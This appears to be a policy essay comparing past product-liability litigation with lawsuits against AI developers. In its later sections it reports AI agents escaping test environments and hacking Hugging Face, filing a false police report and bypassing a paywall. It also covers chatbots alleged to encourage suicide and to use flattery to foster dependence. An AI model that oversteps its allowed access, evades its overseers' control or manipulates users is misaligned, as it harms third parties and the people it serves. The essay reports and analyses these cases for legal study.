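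The FDA allowed silicone implants back on general sale in 2006 and required large follow-up studies. An analysis of the results linked the implants to several rare conditions, though the FDA disputed its methods (Medical Xpress, 2018). The evidence linking implants to a rare lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, is much stronger. The FDA's *Medical Device Reports of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma* counts 1,380 cases and 64 deaths worldwide up to June 2024. At least 1,010 cases involved implants with a textured surface, and 352 involved implants filled with salt water. The texture therefore seems to matter more than the silicone gel, which plaintiffs blamed in the lawsuits of the 1990s. Allergan, which made most of the implants in these reports, recalled its textured models in 2019.

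### Bendectin

As many as a quarter of pregnant American women took Bendectin for nausea when its use was at its peak. In the 1970s, reports of birth defects alarmed a public that remembered thalidomide, a sedative that had left thousands of babies with deformed limbs. An FDA committee reviewed 13 studies in 1980. Eleven found no link to birth defects and two suggested a weak one. The committee concluded that the data as a whole showed no link.

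The lawsuits continued, and by 1983 the manufacturer, Merrell Dow, was paying $10 million a year for insurance, only $3 million less than its total income from the drug (Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues (2014), *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy*). The company stopped selling it. Nearly 2,000 people eventually sued, but no judgment against the company survived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *There’s a Cure for Frivolous Drug Lawsuits*. Merrell Dow had the better case, but the expense of litigation defeated it, as it had defeated smokers who sued cigarette makers.

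The rate of birth defects did not change after a quarter of pregnant women stopped taking Bendectin, though it should have fallen if the drug had been causing them. Hospital admissions for nausea in pregnancy roughly doubled, from 7 per 1,000 births in 1974–80 to 15 or 16 in 1981–87. The second period includes two years when the drug was still on sale, so its withdrawal may not explain the whole increase.

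The FDA approved the same combination in 2013 under the name Diclegis. Its benefit is less certain than its safety. *Doxylamine-pyridoxine for nausea and vomiting of pregnancy randomized placebo controlled trial*, a 2018 reanalysis of the trial behind the approval, found an improvement too small to count as meaningful under the trial's plan.

### Judges as gatekeepers

One of the Bendectin cases changed how American courts treat scientific evidence. Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with limb defects after their mothers took the drug. Their experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier studies. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the facts of the case. Judges can consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether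 other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method is wrong, and whether the field accepts it.

The case went back to the Ninth Circuit, which ruled for Merrell Dow in 1995. It wanted evidence that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of such defects. If a drug multiplies a risk by R, the share of cases among its users that it causes is

(R − 1) ÷ R

That share is above one half only when R is above 2, so only then is the drug more likely than not to have caused a particular child's injury. A drug that raised the risk by 60% would cause three in eight defects among exposed children, yet under this rule none of their families could win without other evidence.

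Critics such as the epidemiologist David Michaels argue that the screening of expert testimony now blocks sound claims too. Companies can attack each study separately, although scientists usually judge the evidence as a whole, and preparing experts for these challenges is expensive. Some harms are also too rare to study conclusively. Sandoz sold the drug Parlodel to stop new mothers producing milk, and in 1994 the FDA moved to end that use after reports of strokes and seizures. Some judges let women's experts testify that Parlodel had caused a stroke, but in 2002 a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude such testimony in one case, partly because the experts relied on reports of individual patients.

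Such reports are weak evidence, and they misled people about silicone and autoimmune disease. But doctors also first noticed the implant lymphoma through them, so a judge who excludes them all will stop some valid claims along with the bad ones. In December 2023 the federal courts made the test more explicit, and the side that calls an expert must now show that the testimony is more likely than not to be reliable.

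### Three industries with a shield

Congress has also limited lawsuits against particular industries. Three of these laws differ greatly in what they left for victims.

| Law | What prompted it | What victims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines, 1986 | Lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine drove manufacturers out of the market | Payment from a no-fault fund, then limited rights to sue |
| Small aircraft, 1994 | Production collapsed and manufacturers blamed liability costs | Claims over aircraft and parts up to 18 years old, with some exceptions for older ones |
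| Guns, 2005 | Dozens of cities sued gun makers over the cost of shootings | Claims over defects, broken sales laws and a few other wrongs; no fund |

Parents blamed the whooping cough vaccine for brain damage. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year, and two of the three American manufacturers had left the market. The third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. Later research mostly cleared the vaccine. In 2006 scientists examined 14 patients with supposed vaccine damage and found that 11 had a genetic mutation that causes severe epilepsy.

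A tax on each dose pays for the vaccine fund, and officials called special masters decide the claims (Reiss, 2026, *Vaccine injury compensation program*). Claimants do not have to prove a defect or carelessness. For injuries on an official list, the law presumes that the vaccine was the cause if symptoms began within a set time. Payments for pain and suffering cannot exceed $250,000, a limit Congress has not raised since 1986.

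By August 2026 special masters had decided 26,670 claims and upheld almost exactly half, according to HRSA (2026), the agency that runs the fund. The fund had paid about $5.6 billion, or roughly $420,000 per successful claim. Thousands of the rejected claims alleged that vaccines cause autism. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) shows that about 85% of recently decided claims ended in payment and that adults bring about 94% of new claims. A payment does not prove that a vaccine caused the injury, because the government had not conceded the claim in 860 of the 1,452 successful cases Pearlman counted.

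A compensation fund can also end up paying very few claimants. People who say a COVID-19 vaccine injured them must use a separate programme for emergency medicines. The HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 8,004 decisions up to June 2026, of which 149 found the person eligible and 90 had led to payment.

The 1986 law seems to have helped vaccine supply. The economist Amy Finkelstein (2004) studied three policies, including this law, that made vaccines more profitable, and found that clinical trials of new vaccines rose about 2.5-fold. Any harm to safety is harder to measure. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the law bars all claims over a vaccine's design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that this left nobody to make sure manufacturers adopt safer designs.

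American manufacturers delivered about 17,800 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Lawsuits were only one reason for the decline; fuel prices and a large supply of used aircraft also hurt sales. After the 1994 law, Cessna resumed making small piston-engine aircraft, and total deliveries reached about 2,800 in 2000, less than a sixth of the 1978 peak.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found that the probability of an accident fell by about 14% when aircraft passed the 18-year limit, apparently because owners who could no longer sue the manufacturer flew less at night, retired old aircraft and took more precautions. This does not show that liability is useless for safety, because a manufacturer cannot redesign an aircraft it sold 18 years ago, and the law still lets people sue over newer ones. The limit also removed little of the incentive to design new aircraft well. At a 10% annual return,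 a manufacturer would need to set aside only 18 cents today to cover a dollar of liability 18 years from now.

The gun law has the weakest justification of the three. Gun makers feared ruinous legal costs, but no shortage of guns threatened the public, and most of the cities' lawsuits were already failing. The FDA regulates vaccines and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, but Congress has barred the federal consumer safety agency from regulating guns. Liability was therefore one of the few outside pressures on how companies designed and sold guns.

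Families of nine victims of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting used one of the gun law's exceptions to sue Remington over its advertising, and its insurers paid $73 million in 2022. In 2025, however, the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Mexico's case against American manufacturers. Little good research exists on how the law affected prices or deaths, partly because it took effect everywhere at once.

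Courts can also protect an industry by finding that federal law preempts claims against it. Law360's *Top Personal Injury, Med Mal News* (2026) lists a Supreme Court decision rejecting state-law claims over cancer warnings on Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting AI developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse if the developers accept certified private oversight.

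### Are lawsuits a good way to control risk?

Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. The Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform estimated that the American tort system cost $443 billion in 2020, of which 53% reached claimants. The rest went to lawyers, insurers and administration. The RAND Corporation estimated that claimants received 42% of the money spent on asbestos litigation up to 2002.

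Product liability lawsuits are also slow. FindLaw's *Products Liability Update* reported that the Bendectin litigation effectively ended in December 1997, almost 18 years after the first major trial and 14 years after the drug had left the market. Results vary widely. Dow Corning won eight of its first 15 implant trials, lost six and had a split result in one. In November 2026 a federal judge said she would reduce an $88 million award over a hernia mesh because it seemed "the product of passion", as Law360's *Judge Will Reduce 'Shocking' $88M Mesh Bellwether Verdict* reported.

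Polinsky and Shavell had argued for larger punitive damages when injurers often escape liability. In 2010, however, they concluded that liability may cost more than it is worth for many widely sold products. Their argument applies where regulators already set good safety standards and customers avoid dangerous products. It is weaker for DuPont's pollution, because regulators knew almost nothing about it and it harmed neighbours who were not customers.

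Regulators often lack the facts until somebody sues. Bolton first used the implant documents in court in 1984, but the FDA did not see them until he handed them over in 1991. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2007) argues that courts are at their best when they bring such facts to light, because discovery can force companies to disclose information they have every reason to keep from regulators.

Internal documents can show what a company knew and whether it tested its product, but they are a poor guide to whether the product causes a disease. A jury angry about the company's conduct may get that question wrong. Independent scientists can answer it separately, as they did for DuPont's neighbours before any illness claims went to trial. In the implant litigation, a judge appointed four experts in 1996, after the main settlements and Dow Corning's bankruptcy. Their work took two years and cost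 $800,000. They found no good evidence that implants caused disease, but the manufacturers had already agreed to pay about $7 billion.

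## How far have AI developers been held liable so far?

By December 2026 there was no public report of a court ordering an AI developer to pay for a death or an injury. Some companies had settled with families on secret terms, and most other claims were still allegations. The largest sum any developer had agreed to pay was $1.5 billion, for copying books.

| Claim | Status in December 2026 | Money |
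|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, over a boy's suicide | Settlement | Undisclosed |
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, over a boy's suicide | Allegation | None |
| Florida and eight other states against OpenAI, over its safety claims | Allegation | None |
| California against OpenAI, over a cyberattack by its AI agents | Allegation | None |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, over pirated books | Settlement | $1.5 billion |
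| *Walters v. OpenAI*, over a false accusation | Judgment for OpenAI | None |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, over wrong advice from an airline's chatbot | Judgment against the airline | C$812 |

Injury claims are recent but growing quickly. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) counted 13 product liability suits as of 7 November 2025, seven of them filed the day before.

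### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, as well as its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked. She said Google had helped develop the technology.

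On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled on the companies' request to dismiss the case, deciding which claims could continue but not whether anyone was liable. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also let Garcia continue suing Google.

The companies had argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Conway answered that they "fail to articulate" why words strung together by a large language model are speech, Futurism reported. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to an Associated Press report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. Cole summarised this as a holding that the output is not protected speech, which goes further than Conway did.

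In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* noted that the Garcia settlement was not yet final when the paper was written. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, probably in part because of the litigation. But no appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges do not have to follow it.

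### Whose words are they?

Section 230 protects companies only for information that somebody else provided. A chatbot composes new sentences, and the law counts anyone who helped to create content as its provider, so the immunity seems unlikely to apply. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said it does not cover generative AI. The opposing argument is that a model builds its answers from other people's writing and in response to a user's prompt, as a search engine does when it shows an extract from a website. That argument is more persuasive when a chatbot quotes a page than when it advises a teenager. Character Technologies did not use Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, but OpenAI has raised it against the Raine family, so a California court may have to decide whether it covers chatbots.

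Free speech is the stronger defence. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, argues that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. For example, courts have rejected suits that blamed songs and video games for suicides and shootings. A commentary from the think tank AEI warns that companies will develop fewer AI tools if Conway eventually decides that chatbot output is not speech and other courts follow her.

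*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) recounts an opposing argument by the scholars Austin and Levy that words count as speech only if the speaker knows what he or she is saying, and a company cannot know in advance what its model will write to each user. But their argument doesn't address users' right to receive information, which does not depend on what the company intended.

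Even if chatbot output is speech, some speech can lead to liability. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of Michelle Carter, who had urged her boyfriend by phone and text message to kill himself. A chatbot's private conversation with one vulnerable person resembles her case more than it resembles a song released to the public. But Carter knew whom she was talking to and what she was urging him to do, and a plaintiff would struggle to prove that anyone at an AI company had that knowledge.

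Plaintiffs can avoid part of this problem by suing over features such as age checks, as they did with social media. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought early wins like Garcia's might either give plaintiffs false hope or lead to enough lawsuits to destroy the AI industry.

### Adam Raine's chat logs

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His father searched his phone and found thousands of pages of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from their side, says the chatbot encouraged Adam to plan his death and helped him do it.

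The parents make the usual product liability claims of strict liability and negligence, for both defective design and failure to warn, and also claim wrongful death and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law (MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*). The Raines' complaint suggests a safer design was possible. They allege that OpenAI could already detect and end dangerous conversations, and that it used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They also allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. In October 2025 they added an allegation that the company had deliberately weakened its rules by replacing an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to continue them. If they prove this, a jury could also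 award punitive damages.

In its answer, filed on 25 November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also said he had broken its terms of use, which require under-18s to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm.

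Both sides can use the logs. A hundred referrals to help suggest that OpenAI had taken some precautions, but also that its software detected the danger a hundred times and let the conversations continue. The Raines had much of their evidence before they sued, whereas smokers' lawyers spent years obtaining cigarette makers' files. The Raines still need discovery to find out what OpenAI's staff knew and why they chose the safety rules they did.

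Seven more suits followed in November 2025. In February 2026, an order titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* assigned the Raines' suit and others to one San Francisco court for pretrial proceedings. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) put the number at twelve. The cases concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. More plaintiffs have sued since, including the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared on 1 December 2026, families were still waiting for a resolution in court, and no verdict or trial date had been publicly reported.

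### Who caused the death?

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They make exceptions, for example for hospitals that fail to protect a patient they know is at risk, and the families need a similar one. The families also have to address the other causes OpenAI points to, though California's "substantial factor" test makes this easier, as it did for Kaley in her case against Meta and YouTube.

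Statistics will not settle these cases. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates is 630,000 people if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. But many of them would have been ill anyway, and the estimate does not show how many became worse because of the chatbot.

When a user harms somebody else, the victim also has to show that the company owed them a duty. Seven suits filed in April 2026 over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public). In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her claim, saying that it could not have known his plans and had no duty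 to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence is harder to use in the Tumbler Ridge cases if OpenAI's system had flagged the account.

A broad duty to report would also have drawbacks. If a system wrongly flagged one user in 100,000 each week, a company with 900 million users would report 9,000 innocent people to the police every week. The duty would be easier to justify if it applied only after an employee had reviewed the conversation and found a credible threat.

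Two rulings from April 2026 dealt with smaller questions. In one, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to put a federal suit on hold for the California state cases. The suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in 2025. Relatives say ChatGPT fed his delusions. According to the Daily Journal, Seeborg reasoned that a failure to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and that OpenAI's knowledge of the risk of self-harm may have differed from its knowledge of the risk of harm to others.

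The other ruling came within days of the complaint, in which a woman said her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it blocked until a hearing in May and to give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). A court can therefore act quickly when a plaintiff asks for a simple precaution instead of money.

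### Did the user agree to arbitrate?

Many chatbot companies' terms require disputes to go to private arbitration. In 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent Jeffery Battle's defamation claim against Microsoft to arbitration. Battle said Microsoft's Bing search engine had confused him with a convicted terrorist. In September 2025 a mother from Texas told a Senate subcommittee that Character Technologies had tried to force her family into arbitration under terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. She said the terms limited the company's liability to $100.

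The clauses are weakest in the most serious cases. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, and the people shot in Tumbler Ridge may never have used ChatGPT or agreed to its terms. A company may also be unable to enforce a clause in another company's contract. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users into arbitration over claims about its cloud-computing deal with OpenAI, though the judge dismissed their antitrust claim.

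Courts also disagree about whether a company's updated terms bind users. Goldman told KQED that the answer often depends on details of the screen where users accept the terms. He was commenting on a suit against Elon Musk's company xAI over deepfakes, in this case realistic fake sexual images of real people.

### False statements

Developers have also been sued over facts their chatbots invented. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon realized the accusation was false, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless or that he had lost anything. In August 2025 Meta settled a similar claim by the activist Robby Starbuck, who became an adviser to the company on political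 bias in AI.

The company that uses a chatbot may be easier to sue than the one that developed it. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's rules did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

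Professionals who rely on a chatbot usually take the blame for its errors. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo et al., 2026) describes courts punishing lawyers whose briefs cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. It is reasonable to hold those lawyers responsible, because they could have checked the citations. But the paper argues that invented cases are a foreseeable result of how the models work, and notes that courts have no settled rule on when the developer should share the liability.

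### Three thousand dollars a book

Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on books was fair use, which doesn't require permission, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. He then let the authors sue on behalf of a class and planned a trial for December.

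American copyright law lets owners of registered works claim damages for each work without proving that they lost a sale. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The class list contained 482,460 works.

| Award per work | Total |
|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
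| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The court had already ruled against Anthropic on keeping the pirated library, so a trial would mainly have decided how much it owed. The highest possible award was more than five times the $13 billion it had just raised from investors. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, to be paid in stages over two years, and promised to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025 but had not made a final decision when Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025) appeared that December.

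Authors and publishers share the money for each book, after legal fees. Even so, $3,100 is perhaps a hundred times what Anthropic would have paid for a copy. The Raines are suing over a much greater loss, but no statute sets an amount of damages for it, and they have to prove what caused it.

### The states sue

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. Rinkerman (2026) calls this the first such suit by a state and notes that Florida's attorney general had also opened a criminal investigation. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share long identical passages.

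The states' main theory is deception, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe, although the chatbot had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida's suit raises similar concerns. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

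As in New Mexico's cases against Meta, the states do not have to prove that the product harmed any particular person. They can also use OpenAI's own statements against it. OpenAI defeated Walters partly by pointing to its warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, while the states allege that it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

California's suit of 16 November 2026 concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions. In July, OpenAI was testing experimental models on cybersecurity tasks when hundreds of agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI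 learned of it only days later, from Hugging Face. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

California claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it endangers everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. It also claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by assuring the public that it tested models in secure conditions with constant monitoring. The state wants a judge to order changes, impose penalties and make the company give up profits from the risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

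OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. But the state says in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted letters.

The nuisance claim is less certain than the deception claim, for which the state only has to compare what OpenAI promised with how it ran its tests. A judge could decide that Hugging Face suffered a private wrong for which it can sue, and that a risk to everyone else does not yet interfere with a public right. But courts can order a company to stop a nuisance before it does more damage, which suits a case about future attacks.

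Four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX a few days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. Besides the July attack, it cites an agent that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. Unlike the attorney general, the groups must have lost money or property themselves to sue under this law.

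### Who answers for an agent?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. An employer is normally liable for what employees do at work, and the simplest rule would treat an AI agent like an employee. The closest American ruling concerns Workday, whose software screens job applicants. Derek Mobley says the software rejected him because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge let his case continue on the theory that Workday was acting as an agent of the employers that used its software. The judge did not hold Workday liable, although Hilbert writes that the court did.

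Hilbert proposes dividing liability among the people who made the relevant choices. A developer chooses what a model learns to pursue, a business that uses the model chooses the task and the safeguards, and a user writes the prompt. Each would be responsible for the harm they could have foreseen. This could be difficult to apply when a user's ordinary instruction leads an agent to do something nobody asked for. Hilbert also accepts that it is hard to decide each party's share of liability, or to prove fault inside a model that nobody fully understands.

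The Hugging Face case avoids most of these difficulties because OpenAI built the models, chose the tests and ran them. The main dispute will probably be whether OpenAI took enough care. Its point that every lab has the same problem could help it show that no safer method was available, but the same point makes it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

### Federal and European investigations

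The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI since the summer of 2026 for possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had demanded documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models. By early December, the FTC had not accused either company of breaking the law.

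According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, possibly that month. Both had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers doubt that it can fine these companies, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and the agents were being tested when they escaped.

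## Which lessons carry over to AI developers?

In September 2024, when hardly anyone had sued an AI developer over an injury, California's governor asked a group of researchers how the state should govern the most advanced AI models. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), drew partly on the history of tobacco. It argued that when a new technology injures people and its makers have hidden safety information, costly lawsuits follow that openness could have avoided. Cigarette makers had to reveal what they knew only after decades of illness and serious damage to their reputations.

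That is a good reason for the public to want openness, but a weaker reason for companies to choose it, because cigarette makers went more than 40 years without paying damages to a smoker and still make large profits. An executive who cared only about money could study the same history and decide to keep quiet.

The researchers did not assume that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives, and noted that many have published safety frameworks. But they wanted outsiders to check what companies say, since cigarette makers had misled people even when good evidence was available. They also used the Morris worm to show what happens when lawmakers leave a new technology to the courts. A graduate student released the worm in 1988, and within a day it compromised 5% to 10% of the computers on the internet. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses he had exploited remained.

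### Safety reports as evidence

A developer's own safety tests can help either side in a lawsuit. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI cited its published safety scorecard and said that GPT-4o had passed its tests on users' mental health. The family alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into one week so that it could launch the model a day before Google's Gemini.

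*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article by Ramakrishnan, explains why a company might prefer not to look for risks. A record of careful testing is evidence of reasonable care, but it can also help a plaintiff prove causation and show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can order them to test and report. AI developers have mostly had no such regulator.

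A company might fear that its own research will become evidence against it, as Meta's research on teenagers did in Santa Fe and Los Angeles. California's complaint now includes OpenAI's admissions about losing control of its agents. Publishing test results protects a company if it acted on what it found, but exposes it to liability if it found a danger and launched anyway.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures penalize developers for staying silent about harm. A developer that loses a case could owe extra damages if it had failed to investigate or disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for it. After a catastrophe, directors and officers of a company without such experts could be personally liable.

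### What is easier to prove, and what is harder

Some problems that defeated smokers in court are smaller for people suing AI developers. A chatbot company usually stores its users' conversations, so a family can often see what the product did and when. The account history also shows which chatbot a person used, whereas Rose Cipollone had smoked three companies' cigarettes. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and some of the lawyers now suing them had already spent years on the social media cases.

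Finding an expert witness may be harder because, as Ramakrishnan points out, most of the expertise is inside the companies. Many independent testers used to work there and may still own shares, and they depend on the companies for access to the models. He therefore proposes that some model behaviour should be enough to get a case to a jury without further proof of negligence. For example, if a model outputs text urging a user to kill himself, the jury could infer that the developer had been negligent.

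Several companies may also contribute to one product. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built with models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If a business injured someone while using Manus, the victim would have good reason to sue Anthropic, which has money and is within reach of American courts, even if the startup or the business was more at fault.

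Open-weight models create a further difficulty because anyone can download and run them, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer has no logs of how people use them. The victim of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer can, perversely, make causation harder to prove by choosing the riskier form of release. A negligence rule partly corrects this, because a jury can find the release itself careless. Ball has the opposite worry, that any liability for open models would be close to strict liability, because a developer could always have kept more control by not releasing the weights.

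### Harm that no company could pay for

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court might order. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could cause $500 billion of harm. Bankruptcy limits its loss to $50 billion, so it has only a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the harm. If the chance of the accident is 1%, the expected harm is $5 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $500 million. The company would therefore not spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the expected net benefit to society would be $4 billion.

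Learned Hand's test for a worthwhile precaution was B < P × L. For a company worth W, where W is smaller than the loss L, the test becomes

B < P × W

Ramakrishnan gives a fuller example, in which a company worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns show the cost of each programme plus the expected loss.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for the company | Total for society |
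|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the company would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better, because a company can escape liability by being careful. In his example, this holds if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. The company would then spend $50 million on that programme, because the basic one would cost it $60 million in all. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the company would do better to buy the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

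Liability can even make things worse after a disaster. A company that expects a judgment that would bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it might rush ahead with a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

It is uncertain how close the largest developers are to this position. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, found little evidence that they would be judgment-proof, because they control enormous assets. But he considered losses only up to about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, and a $500 billion loss would be 25 times that. Much of an AI company's value also consists of expected future profits, and that value could disappear after a catastrophe, when victims would need compensation.

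### Making near misses expensive

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares building advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do those things must pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were, and Weil wants the same rule for AI developers. He accepts that this is not enough for the largest harms. If an AI system killed a million people, he writes, compensation would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to prevent even greater harm.

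In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes a remedy: charge the company for the catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of damage, and a failure of that kind has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $500 billion instead. If the company could pay only $50 billion, $450 billion would go unpaid. A court would therefore add one-thousandth of that unpaid amount, $450 million, to the $10 million. The logic is the same as Polinsky and Shavell's, except that the company would escape payment by going bankrupt rather than by avoiding detection.

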